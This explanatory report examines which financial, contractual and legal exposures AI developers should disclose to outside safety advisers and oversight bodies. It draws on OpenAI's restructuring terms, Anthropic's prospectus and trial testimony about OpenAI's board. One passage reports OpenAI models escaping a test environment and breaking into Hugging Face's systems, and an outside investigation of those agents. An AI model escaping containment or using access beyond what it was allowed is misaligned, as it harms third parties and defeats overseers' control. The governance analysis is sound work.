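# What external safety advisory boards at AI developers should be told about financial and contractual conflicts

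## Who advises AI developers on safety, and what conflicts are at issue?

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic ask people outside the company to judge whether their products are safe, and the answers can cost the companies money. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, would allow erotic conversation for adults. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on well-being and AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI had told the council's members that it was going ahead with "adult mode", and when they met its representatives in January 2026, they unanimously opposed the plan, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get access to adult mode. OpenAI's system for guessing users' ages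 had at one point mistaken about 12 percent of minors for adults, and about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. These details come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report that relies largely on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Following the council's advice meant forgoing the growth and extra revenue that Altman had suggested explicit content would bring, at a time when OpenAI's losses were mounting. But OpenAI also faced lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to harm, which gave it a reason to drop the feature. It shelved adult mode indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Because all three groups objected, it is hard to tell how much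 the council influenced the decision.

The hoped-for revenue and the lawsuits are each an *exposure*, meaning a contractual, financial or legal stake through which a safety recommendation would help or hurt the developer or its executives. It is not obvious whether OpenAI should have told the council how much it expected to earn from adult mode and what the lawsuits might cost. An adviser who knows the sums may be more sceptical of the company's reassurances, or she may start weighing the company's money against its users' safety, which is not part of her role.

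### Bodies with power and bodies without it

The well-being council is an *advisory body*, a group of outsiders whose recommendations the developer may ignore. Outside evaluators and auditors are usually advisory too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, can report that a model is risky, and the developer can release it anyway. An evaluator has one advantage over a council because it runs its own tests and doesn't have to rely on a briefing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, plans to admit "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company.

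An *oversight body* has some power over the developer's decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of its board, can hold back the release of a model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has indirect power because it elects four of the company's seven directors, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported. But according to thezvi's reading of the company's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if they act together with the company's employees.

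The stakes of disclosing financial information to these bodies depend on how much power they have. A committee that stops a release directly causes the developer's financial loss. A council's advice costs the developer nothing until managers act on it, and they can ignore advice they think is too expensive. The bodies also differ in what information they may demand to see.

### Whose conflict?

Most rules on conflicts of interest concern an *adviser-side conflict*, a stake that the adviser holds, such as fees, shares or research funding from the developer. A professor who owned OpenAI shares while sitting on its council would have this kind of conflict. A *company-side conflict* is an exposure that gives the developer or its managers a reason to prefer one recommendation over another. OpenAI had such a conflict when it asked a council that held no shares about a feature it expected to make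 money.

Barring safety advisers from holding a company's shares does not remove the conflicts of the managers who brief them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the American public, describes the trustees of Anthropic's trust as "financially disinterested". That rule is sensible and removes one source of bias. But a trustee with no shares still learns much of what she knows about a model from managers whose company owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing. Those managers can choose which test results to present first, how to word the question and when to ask it, and these choices can bias her judgment even if they are made in good faith.

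Advisers' and developers' conflicts also have different remedies. An adviser can sell her shares, refuse the fee or sit out the decision. A developer has to make decisions about its own products, so its conflict remains, and the open question is whether to tell the adviser about it. The adviser knows her own holdings and can declare them, but only the developer can see most of its contracts.

The two kinds of conflict overlap when an adviser has a stake in one of the developer's business partners. Suppose an adviser to Anthropic owns shares in Broadcom, the chip company, and declares them. Broadcom supplies equipment that Anthropic leases, and it has agreed to help finance the payments, so a recommendation to stop a large training run might lower the value of her shares. She can judge how serious her conflict is only if she knows the terms of those deals. A rule about advisers' holdings therefore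 works badly when the company does not share its contracts with them.

### The exposures, and how large they are

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on October 26, 2026, amended it on November 2 and listed on the Nasdaq on November 19. The filings show outsiders in unusual detail what a safety recommendation could cost a developer.

Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none accounted for more than 10 percent, Financial Express (2026) reported from the prospectus. Nine-month revenue was $33.24 billion, so those five customers brought in roughly $8.3 billion. In the first half of the year, 48 percent of revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, for which Anthropic relies on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use the models, so withdrawing or restricting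 a popular model would cut income at once, even without a penalty clause. Contracts with delivery dates can add to the loss. If a developer has promised a bank a new model by March and owes a penalty for each week of delay, following an adviser's recommendation to test for eight more weeks would incur eight penalties.

Compute, meaning the chips and data centres on which models train and run, is where the sums become enormous. The total depends on what one counts:

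- In September, Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) described a confidential draft of the prospectus with at least $518 billion of planned spending over a decade with six partners. About 80 percent of it was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.
- For the October filing, Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), retelling a Fortune article, added $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that Anthropic had reserved for later years.
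- In the November amendment Anthropic gave an aggregate of $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, and estimated another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without fixed amounts.

National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) compared versions of the filing and found that Anthropic had left its table of contractual obligations blank in the October filing and in every earlier confidential draft. Until November, therefore, no outsider could have read the full total in the public prospectus.

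The terms matter more to a safety adviser than the total. The table below combines the terms Reuters found in the September draft with amounts, most of them later, from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount | What happens if Anthropic wants less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom | about $161 billion, in equipment leases | Neither side can cancel unless the other defaults |
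| Google | about $121 billion | Anthropic pays the shortfall |
| Amazon | about $110 billion | Terms similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Anthropic can cancel only if Microsoft commits a material breach and fails to cure it |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | up to $120.5 billion | Anthropic could cancel most of the earlier, smaller commitment on 90 days' notice |

An adviser who heard only "$895 billion" would overestimate the cost of a short pause, since most of that money is due years from now and Anthropic can avoid paying some of it. Within 12 months, $69.8 billion is due. That averages about $17 billion a quarter, roughly all of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. The pressure may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated that the five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion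 a year once delivered, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace.

A pause in training would probably waste less than these numbers suggest. Training, research and internal use took about two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so a pause could idle a lot of chips. But Anthropic also reports that customers want more computing than it can supply, so it could presumably turn some of the idle chips over to them. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale brought in more. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, promised on the day of the listing to take "as long as is necessary" over safety and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The cash makes that promise easier to keep, but there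 is still a reason to prefer a recommendation that keeps the chips in use.

Investor terms can make slower growth directly costly. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes (debt that the holder can turn into shares) to Broadcom to cover lease payments. The interest rate is 9 percent, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, it rises to 13 percent and Broadcom may convert the notes at 85 percent of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), which retells Fortune. On the full $42 billion, the four extra percentage points would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. An adviser who recommends holding back a profitable model for two quarters might trigger that clause without knowing it exists. Broadcom, Google and Microsoft also bought shares alongside the public offering, so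 companies that sell computing to Anthropic also gain when its share price rises.

Executives also have personal financial stakes. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering, worth about $250 million at an assumed price of $74. The founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 percent of their shares eventually, which weakens the personal motive somewhat. Still, a public warning about a model in the week before the sale would have cost them more than the same warning a year earlier. Executives' holdings in other companies are harder for an adviser to spot. For example, a chief executive who owns part of a company supplying electricity to the developer's data centres profits from each expansion, which a safety recommendation might delay.

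### Lawsuits, investigations and who pays for harm

Legal exposure can push a developer in either direction, as OpenAI's position in 2026 shows. In February a shooter killed six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the alleged shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, and the company had closed the account without alerting the police. Families of seven victims sued in April, and people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, NPR). The new complaints allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled investigators who wanted to contact the police. OpenAI says the claims about its decision-making are false. Before the September filings, NPR had counted more than 30 suits against OpenAI and other AI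 companies over harm involving chatbot users, most of them about ChatGPT.

In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman, and its attorney general is conducting a separate criminal investigation over another shooting. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating the company that same month, days after it had confidentially filed for its own share offering. New York subpoenaed records on advertising, user engagement, the treatment of minors and internal policies.

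Suppose OpenAI asks an adviser whether it should report more threatening users to the police. OpenAI has a reason to welcome a stricter rule, because it might prevent another tragedy and another lawsuit. But a written finding that the old rule was too lax could help the people already suing OpenAI, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer a vaguer answer.

Indemnities and insurance determine who bears the loss when something goes wrong. A developer that has indemnified its customers against harm from a model, meaning it has promised to cover their losses, stands to lose more from a flaw than one that has not. An insurance policy that excludes dangers the company already knew about could make managers reluctant to receive a warning in writing. Guarantees give other companies similar motives. In one $63 billion deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will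 buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover part of the lenders' loss, up to about $43 billion. This gives Broadcom a reason to oppose any recommendation that threatens Anthropic's income.

### When an exposure is material

Nobody could read all of this before every recommendation, and most of it would be irrelevant. Disclosure is usually limited to *material* exposures, meaning those a reasonable adviser would consider important to know about before making the recommendation. American securities law applies a similar test, with a reasonable investor in the adviser's place.

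Whether a financial interest is material depends on the question the adviser is asked, not only on the sum involved. For the adviser whom OpenAI asks about reporting users to the police, the Tumbler Ridge suits are material because they concern that very decision and what she writes may affect OpenAI's position in court. OpenAI's share of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, is probably a far larger sum, but it is not material because OpenAI would owe the same amount under any rule on police reports. If OpenAI instead asks her whether to stop a training run for three months, the data-centre costs become material. The Tumbler Ridge suits are then mostly no longer material, because they concern conversations with a product already on the market.

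Some exposures are hard to sort this way. The 42-state investigation covers so much of OpenAI's business that it is relevant to almost any recommendation about ChatGPT. An adviser on child safety would surely want to know about it, but someone testing whether a model can break into computer networks probably would not.

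## What are these bodies entitled to be told today?

An adviser can't judge whether a contract is material if she doesn't know about it. She may learn of it because the company chooses to tell her, or because she has an *information right*, an enforceable entitlement to be given certain information or to demand it. Even a trustee who may demand any document has to suspect that it exists before asking for it, and few safety experts would think to ask whether a contract with a bank penalizes the company for delivering a model late.

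Outsiders know about these rights mainly from OpenAI's settlement with two state governments, accounts of Anthropic's trust by the company and its lawyers, and Anthropic's filings. Most of the contracts that contain the details are private. Managers may be sharing information that the public documents don't promise, but if they stop, the adviser has no public promise to cite.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

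In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the change, and in exchange OpenAI made commitments that define what its Safety and Security Committee can do.

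The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also required the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power to halt releases.

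Both states guaranteed information to only one member, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He sits on the Foundation's board and is not allowed to sit on the company's, but he can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company regularly shares with its directors, plus anything else it shares with them about the safety and security of AI. The memorandum's clauses on the committee do not mention contracts, investments or lawsuits.

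Even so, Kolter probably sees a good deal of financial information. Boards normally receive financial reports, so he should know OpenAI's revenue, cash and largest obligations. OpenAI also had to create an Audit and Risk Committee, and Kolter can sit in on its meetings, where directors usually hear about litigation and big contractual risks.

Kolter's right to information is unclear when the information is neither routine nor obviously about safety. Suppose OpenAI's finance team sends the directors a one-off note explaining that a large customer can walk away if a new model arrives after March. A company lawyer could say that the note concerns a sales contract. Kolter would have a clear right to hear about the deadline only if the directors discussed it at a meeting, since he can attend their meetings. If managers never told the directors, he would have no claim to the information, because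 his rights depend on what the directors receive and the memorandum gives him no separate power to demand a contract.

Elsewhere in the memorandum, California's lawyers gave their own office a much stronger right to information. The Foundation must notify the attorney general 21 days before it consents to certain major changes, such as a change of control. The notice must include "all material facts" needed to evaluate the change, and it does not count as filed if required information is missing. The attorney general can also request further material information and must receive it promptly. A similar clause for the committee would have been easy to write. It could have required OpenAI to disclose all material exposures when it asked for approval of a model, and the request would not have counted until it did. Perhaps nobody thought of it, or perhaps the negotiators assumed that a committee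 with the power to refuse approval would not need such a clause.

That assumption has some support. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally asked twice for a model to be delayed. Many other times it had asked for more information or data before its final review, which had also delayed models. He said he had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring. A committee that can withhold approval until it gets an answer has a right to information in practice, even without a clause granting one. The testimony also partly answers a critic named Weissman, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) at the time of the restructuring that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But Kolter did not describe what the committee had asked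 for. If it was test data, which seems likely, his testimony shows little about whether the committee would be given a contract to read, or whether it has ever wanted one.

The same critics doubt that the committee can ask the right questions. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. After a server crash on July 4, the company resumed its cyber evaluations within three days. OpenAI has not publicly said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs, which were technical facts within its remit. If managers did not pass them on, it is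 hard to believe that they volunteered the commercial reasons for keeping the tests on schedule.

A clause on resources might help the committee. It requires the company to give the Foundation the services it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to the company's employees. In principle, the committee could use the clause to get an hour with OpenAI's head of contracts, or to get a lawyer to read the cloud agreements. But if the company and the Foundation disagree about what is reasonable, the full Foundation board decides. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical assessment, reports that nine of that board's 11 members also sit on the company's board, so the committee would be appealing largely to the people who run the company it wants to question.

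The overlap has one advantage, since committee members who are also company directors learn about the company's contracts as directors. The two people who sit only on the Foundation's board rely on other arrangements. Kolter has the rights in the memorandum. The other, Paul Christiano, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems in line with human interests. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he joined its board and the committee in September 2026 and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. An observer can listen to the directors, but the announcement did not specify which papers he would receive, and the memorandum guarantees papers only to the chair.

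Christiano's appointment came with a published rule about his own conflicts. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models, and he must stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there. This rule is meant to protect the government from his tie to OpenAI, but the public doesn't know whether OpenAI has to tell him about its ties to anyone else.

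Those ties include personal investments by OpenAI's leaders. About two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and board member Adam D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which relies on evidence from the Musk trial. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion energy company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI. In all, he holds more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

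These stakes matter to the committee because of the order in which OpenAI makes decisions. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision. When it reviews one of Altman's decisions, he may know more about his own holdings than anyone else in the room. OpenAI promised the attorneys general that it would have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but it hasn't published their details. The policies may well require executives to declare such stakes to the company's board, where Kolter could learn of them as an observer. If declarations went only to the legal department, he would have to rely on court reporting.

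The contract that creates the committee's approval right and the 2024 resolution that sets out its authority are also unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how much "safety and security" covers. Not For Private Gain asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. That contract is a good test of the term's scope because it brings in money and also determines what the military may do with the models. The chair is entitled to whatever the directors see about it if OpenAI classes it as a safety matter, but only to the routine papers and what he hears in meetings if OpenAI classes it as a sale.

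### Knowing about an interest and weighing it

The two states also required OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and the directors may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, and according to the California Attorney General's memorandum, it also applies to the committee's members when they act in that role. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called it the most important concession the states had won.

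The rule bars committee members from treating money as a reason for a decision, but it doesn't restrict what financial information they may know. That information has legitimate uses other than being weighed in the decision.

Suppose OpenAI asks the committee to approve a model and will owe a customer $200 million if the release slips by six weeks. A member who votes to approve the model to spare OpenAI that payment has broken the rule. Another member might respond to the figure by asking who chose the safety tests, whether anyone cut them short, and whether an outside group could repeat the most important one before the vote. She has used the figure to decide how far to trust the evidence, and then judged the evidence on safety alone. That seems consistent with the mission, since a committee that is too trusting will approve models it should have stopped.

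The rule also binds the company's directors, but a ban on weighing stockholders' interests is nearly unenforceable if the people enforcing it don't know what those interests are. For example, the directors might approve the restart of a training run a week after a security incident. They may have excellent technical reasons, but if a payment from an investor depended on finishing the run by the end of the quarter, the committee would want to ask whether the payment had influenced the restart date. It can ask this only if it knows about the payment.

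Disclosure could also bias members' judgment. A member who knows about the $200 million may find a borderline test result slightly more reassuring, perhaps without noticing. She could also overcorrect and reject a safe model to prove her independence. The rule in OpenAI's charter prevents neither problem, because it relies on people being able to set aside what they have been told not to consider.

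Directors could also present financial concerns as concerns about the mission. The Foundation owns 26 percent of the company and intends to spend the proceeds on charity. Not For Private Gain puts the stake at close to $200 billion. A director could argue that a costly delay would harm humanity by leaving less money for curing diseases, or that a poorer OpenAI would fall behind a less careful rival. These are arguments about the mission, at least in form, and it is not clear that the rule excludes them. A committee with the figures could check whether a six-week delay would really threaten the Foundation's grants, though it almost certainly would not, given the size of the stake. Without the figures, the committee would have to take the director's word for it.

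### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's directors work under nearly the opposite instruction. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation without OpenAI's special rule, so it has to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's job is to make sure that Anthropic does this responsibly. Trustees can hardly judge whether the company has balanced money and safety fairly without information about both.

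The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also have a broader right to information than Kolter does. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who all advised Anthropic on the trust's design, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a separate agreement with the company lets the trustees request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the trust's purpose. They can therefore ask about contracts and lawsuits if they can explain why they need the information, whether or not the company has already told its directors.

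However, Anthropic may withhold information for certain purposes, and the lawyers' examples include protecting confidential customer information. This exception could cover the terms a safety adviser most needs to see, such as a delivery date in a bank's contract or a customer's right to a refund if Anthropic restricts a model. Its effect on the cloud deals is harder to predict, because the cloud companies also resell Anthropic's models and a cautious company lawyer might treat some of their terms as customer information too.

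Anthropic can also refuse requests whose cost or effort is clearly unreasonable and clearly exceeds the benefit to the trust. That standard is fairly high, and a request for one contract would fall well short of it. A request for every contract that could affect any safety decision might meet it, which is another reason trustees need some idea of what they are looking for.

The company must also give the trust some information without being asked. The trust's special shares, called Class T, entitle it to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company's business or organisation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes these as actions that could "significantly alter the corporation or its business". A commitment to spend $100 billion on computing might qualify on a generous reading, but neither the company nor its lawyers named contracts as an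 example.

Only one notice provision has published numbers, and it concerns control of the company. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a close reading of the pre-IPO charter, found that Anthropic had to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the voting power. Its author would have preferred a threshold of 2 percent. The difference matters greatly for financing deals. Broadcom's right to turn up to $42 billion of notes into shares would give it only two or three percent of a company worth $2 trillion, so this provision would not have alerted the trustees. Five days is also a short time for part-time trustees to understand a transaction that their own lawyers have never seen.

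It also isn't certain how much of this still applies after the move to the stock market, because the lawyers were writing in 2023 and Anthropic has since rearranged its share classes. According to its prospectus, the Class T stock carries no economic rights and, apart from its power over board seats, no vote on matters put to stockholders generally. A new founders' share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on those matters.

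Trustees can be told about the company's finances and still meet the rule that they be financially disinterested. A trustee with no shares can read every contract Anthropic has signed and remain disinterested, just as a judge can read a company's accounts without having a stake in the verdict. If anything, disinterested people are the safest to show the contracts to, because they could profit from what they learn only by breaking insider trading rules.

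A more serious obstacle is the role Anthropic expects the trust to play. Anthropic's original description said it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or "ordinary commercial strategy", and wanted it to focus on extreme events and long-range issues. A manager reluctant to hand over a sales contract could argue that it was a matter of commercial strategy and so outside the trust's purpose. The trustees could reasonably reply that the same description gives, as an example of their purpose, making sure the company's leaders have an incentive to evaluate future models carefully instead of racing to be first to market. Trustees can't assess that incentive without looking at what leaders gain from a fast release.

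A trustee who obtains a contract and finds that it penalises delay still can't stop a release herself. She can raise it with the directors or, in an extreme case, join the other trustees in replacing some of them. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They are closer to individual decisions than the trustees are, and as directors they have legal rights to the company's records. Much of the trust's influence over a particular model therefore depends on whether it has elected directors who will ask about the money.

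Even the board's role in a release is uncertain. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. If management can make that decision on its own, even a trust with full information rights might learn of a conflict only after customers had the model. thezvi concluded from the same prospectus that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its information rights fit that description. They would be much more useful to a trustee investigating a proposed merger than to one with a week to comment on a new model.

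Now that Anthropic has gone public, its trustees no longer have to request some information. The amended prospectus includes the founders' shareholdings, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had about 245 million shares at the end of September, possibly including some stock options. At the $74 a share assumed before the offering, they were worth about $18 billion. A trustee can now work out roughly what a 10 percent fall in the share price would cost him. But Anthropic wrote its disclosures for investors, who mostly want to know whether the company can pay its bills, and the company-wide totals don't show which payments an eight-week delay would affect.

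### The panel that could end a contract

The safety decisions of the bodies discussed so far can have financial effects. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a deal under which a technical finding would directly change their contract. If OpenAI declared that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

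These terms gave each company a strong interest in the panel's answer. OpenAI would benefit if the panel said yes, and Microsoft would benefit if it said no or took several years to decide. The experts could hardly have missed this, because the companies had publicly linked the terms to the panel's decision. But the announcement did not include the size of the payments, how the companies would choose the panel, or what evidence the panel could demand.

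The panel would still have been better placed than a safety committee in one respect, because each company had a reason to point out what the other left out. If OpenAI showed the panel only its most flattering test results, Microsoft would want the experts to see the rest, and it had the money and technical staff to find them. When managers ask a safety committee to approve a release, nobody fills Microsoft's role. The users who might be hurt aren't present, and the customers and investors with a stake in the decision usually want approval too.

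A contract can also remove a conflict, leaving nothing to disclose. If the companies had agreed that OpenAI's payments would run until a fixed date, the panel's conclusion would not have affected the payments, and the experts would not have needed to know about them. Similarly, if a developer's contract with a customer excuses any delay that an outside safety body recommends, the developer faces no penalty for that delay and has none to explain to its advisers. This works only for terms the developer can negotiate, so it can't remove the revenue lost when a popular model stays off the market.

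### Expert councils and evaluators

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI has much less to rely on. When OpenAI introduced the council's eight members, it asked them to advise on what healthy interactions with AI should look like, and it kept responsibility for the decisions. The announcement gave them no right to documents. In the dispute over adult mode, the members knew which decision they were commenting on, but the announcement did not require OpenAI to tell them how much it expected the feature to earn or how the lawsuits over ChatGPT might affect its choice.

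A council member who wants that information can ask for it, and OpenAI can refuse. Her remaining option is to resign and explain why, if her agreement with the company allows her to. Threatening to do so may give her some leverage, since public resignations from a council harm a company more than having no council. But she can make the threat credibly perhaps only once, so she would want to save it for something more serious than a revenue forecast.

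Outside evaluators have better access than advisory boards, but mostly to information that doesn't concern financial or contractual conflicts. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation of the behaviour, reasoning and collaboration of the AI agents involved in the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators can study these from technical records. To find out why people at OpenAI resumed the tests three days after a server crash, an investigator would need emails, schedules and perhaps customer contracts, because the agents' messages to one another could not show whether a release date had made anyone at the company impatient.

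Embedded evaluators could come closer to an answer because they can see how decisions are made. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic has committed to admitting them whatever its competitors do, although it wants its other proposals for slowing AI development to apply to the whole industry. An evaluator working in Anthropic's office might hear that a sales team has promised a model by March, but only by luck. A company that wants her to know such things would have to give her the right to see the relevant contracts or question the people who negotiated them.

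An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as her access. If she can publish without the company's approval, she can warn the public about a model, but such agreements usually let the company remove trade secrets and customers' confidential information. If Anthropic could black out a delivery date because it appeared in a customer's contract, readers would learn that the evaluator thought the tests had been rushed, but not why. A narrower exception would protect the customer nearly as well. It would let the company remove the customer's name and the price, but not the fact that there was a deadline and that missing it would have cost money.

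## What happened when technology companies left their overseers uninformed?

In five episodes since 2016, boards and panels sometimes lacked a commercial fact, such as who owned an investment fund. Sometimes they didn't know how a product worked or whether anyone had reviewed it. In other cases they knew enough to object, but the company went ahead anyway. Requiring developers to disclose their exposures would help only with missing commercial facts, so it matters how often those were the problem.

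### OpenAI's board and the launch of ChatGPT

In 2022 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole organisation and could dismiss its chief executive. Most of the public evidence about what its members knew comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, which went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Musk accused the two men of betraying the charity he had helped fund. The former directors who testified included Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Shivon Zilis, who has worked for several of Musk's companies.

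None of these three is neutral. Toner and McCauley voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and left the board when he came back. Zilis has four children with Musk. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that, by her own account, she did not tell Altman and Brockman that Musk was the father until July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it.

OpenAI did not ask its board about ChatGPT before releasing it in November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee him. Zilis said the entire board had expressed "extreme concern" that something so big had happened without any communication.

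The directors didn't know there was a decision to make, which was a more basic gap than not seeing a contract or a test result. A commercial fact may also have been relevant. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers claimed that Microsoft had told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure Microsoft's next $10 billion. OpenAI began negotiating that investment in the summer of 2022, a few months before the launch.

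The filing is weak evidence that OpenAI released ChatGPT to satisfy Microsoft, because it is one side's account and the chatbot was free at first. Still, a director asked to approve the launch would have wanted to know about a revenue target with $10 billion attached to it. The board approved the Microsoft deal in 2023, with Zilis voting in favour, but the trial coverage doesn't establish whether the directors knew about the target when ChatGPT came out.

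Altman told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the Board", and said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and developers could already use similar models, so it is believable that managers didn't think the board needed to know about the launch. But the board missed other things too, which makes that explanation less reassuring.

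### Missing facts about safety reviews

In her deposition, McCauley agreed that six incidents, three of them concerning safety reviews, had contributed to the decision to fire Altman. Altman had told the directors that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, a claim McCauley considered a misrepresentation. He had not told them about a test release of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without review by the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft. He had also said that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, from review, but McCauley said the directors saw screenshots indicating that this was false.

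Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave similar evidence. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Her account is somewhat more credible because she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors to justify firing him.

McCauley's other incidents were the ChatGPT launch, Altman's slowness in adding an AI safety expert to the board, and a claim that he had misrepresented her views about whether Toner should leave. None of the six incidents was about an undisclosed financial interest. If disclosure of such interests had been required, the directors still would not have learned about the test in India or that what they had heard about GPT-4 Turbo was wrong. They needed accurate answers to ordinary safety questions, and McCauley testified that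 they "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported.

Some of the incidents may have had a commercial motive. Skipping a review gets a product out sooner, and a director who knew about a launch deadline might have asked harder questions about whether anyone had reviewed the product. But this is speculation, because the published testimony does not connect any skipped review to a particular contract or payment.

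### The Startup Fund

The clearest example of a commercial fact the board lacked is Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI gave those companies some of its engineers' time and expertise. The directors knew the fund existed, but Toner said they didn't know Altman owned it.

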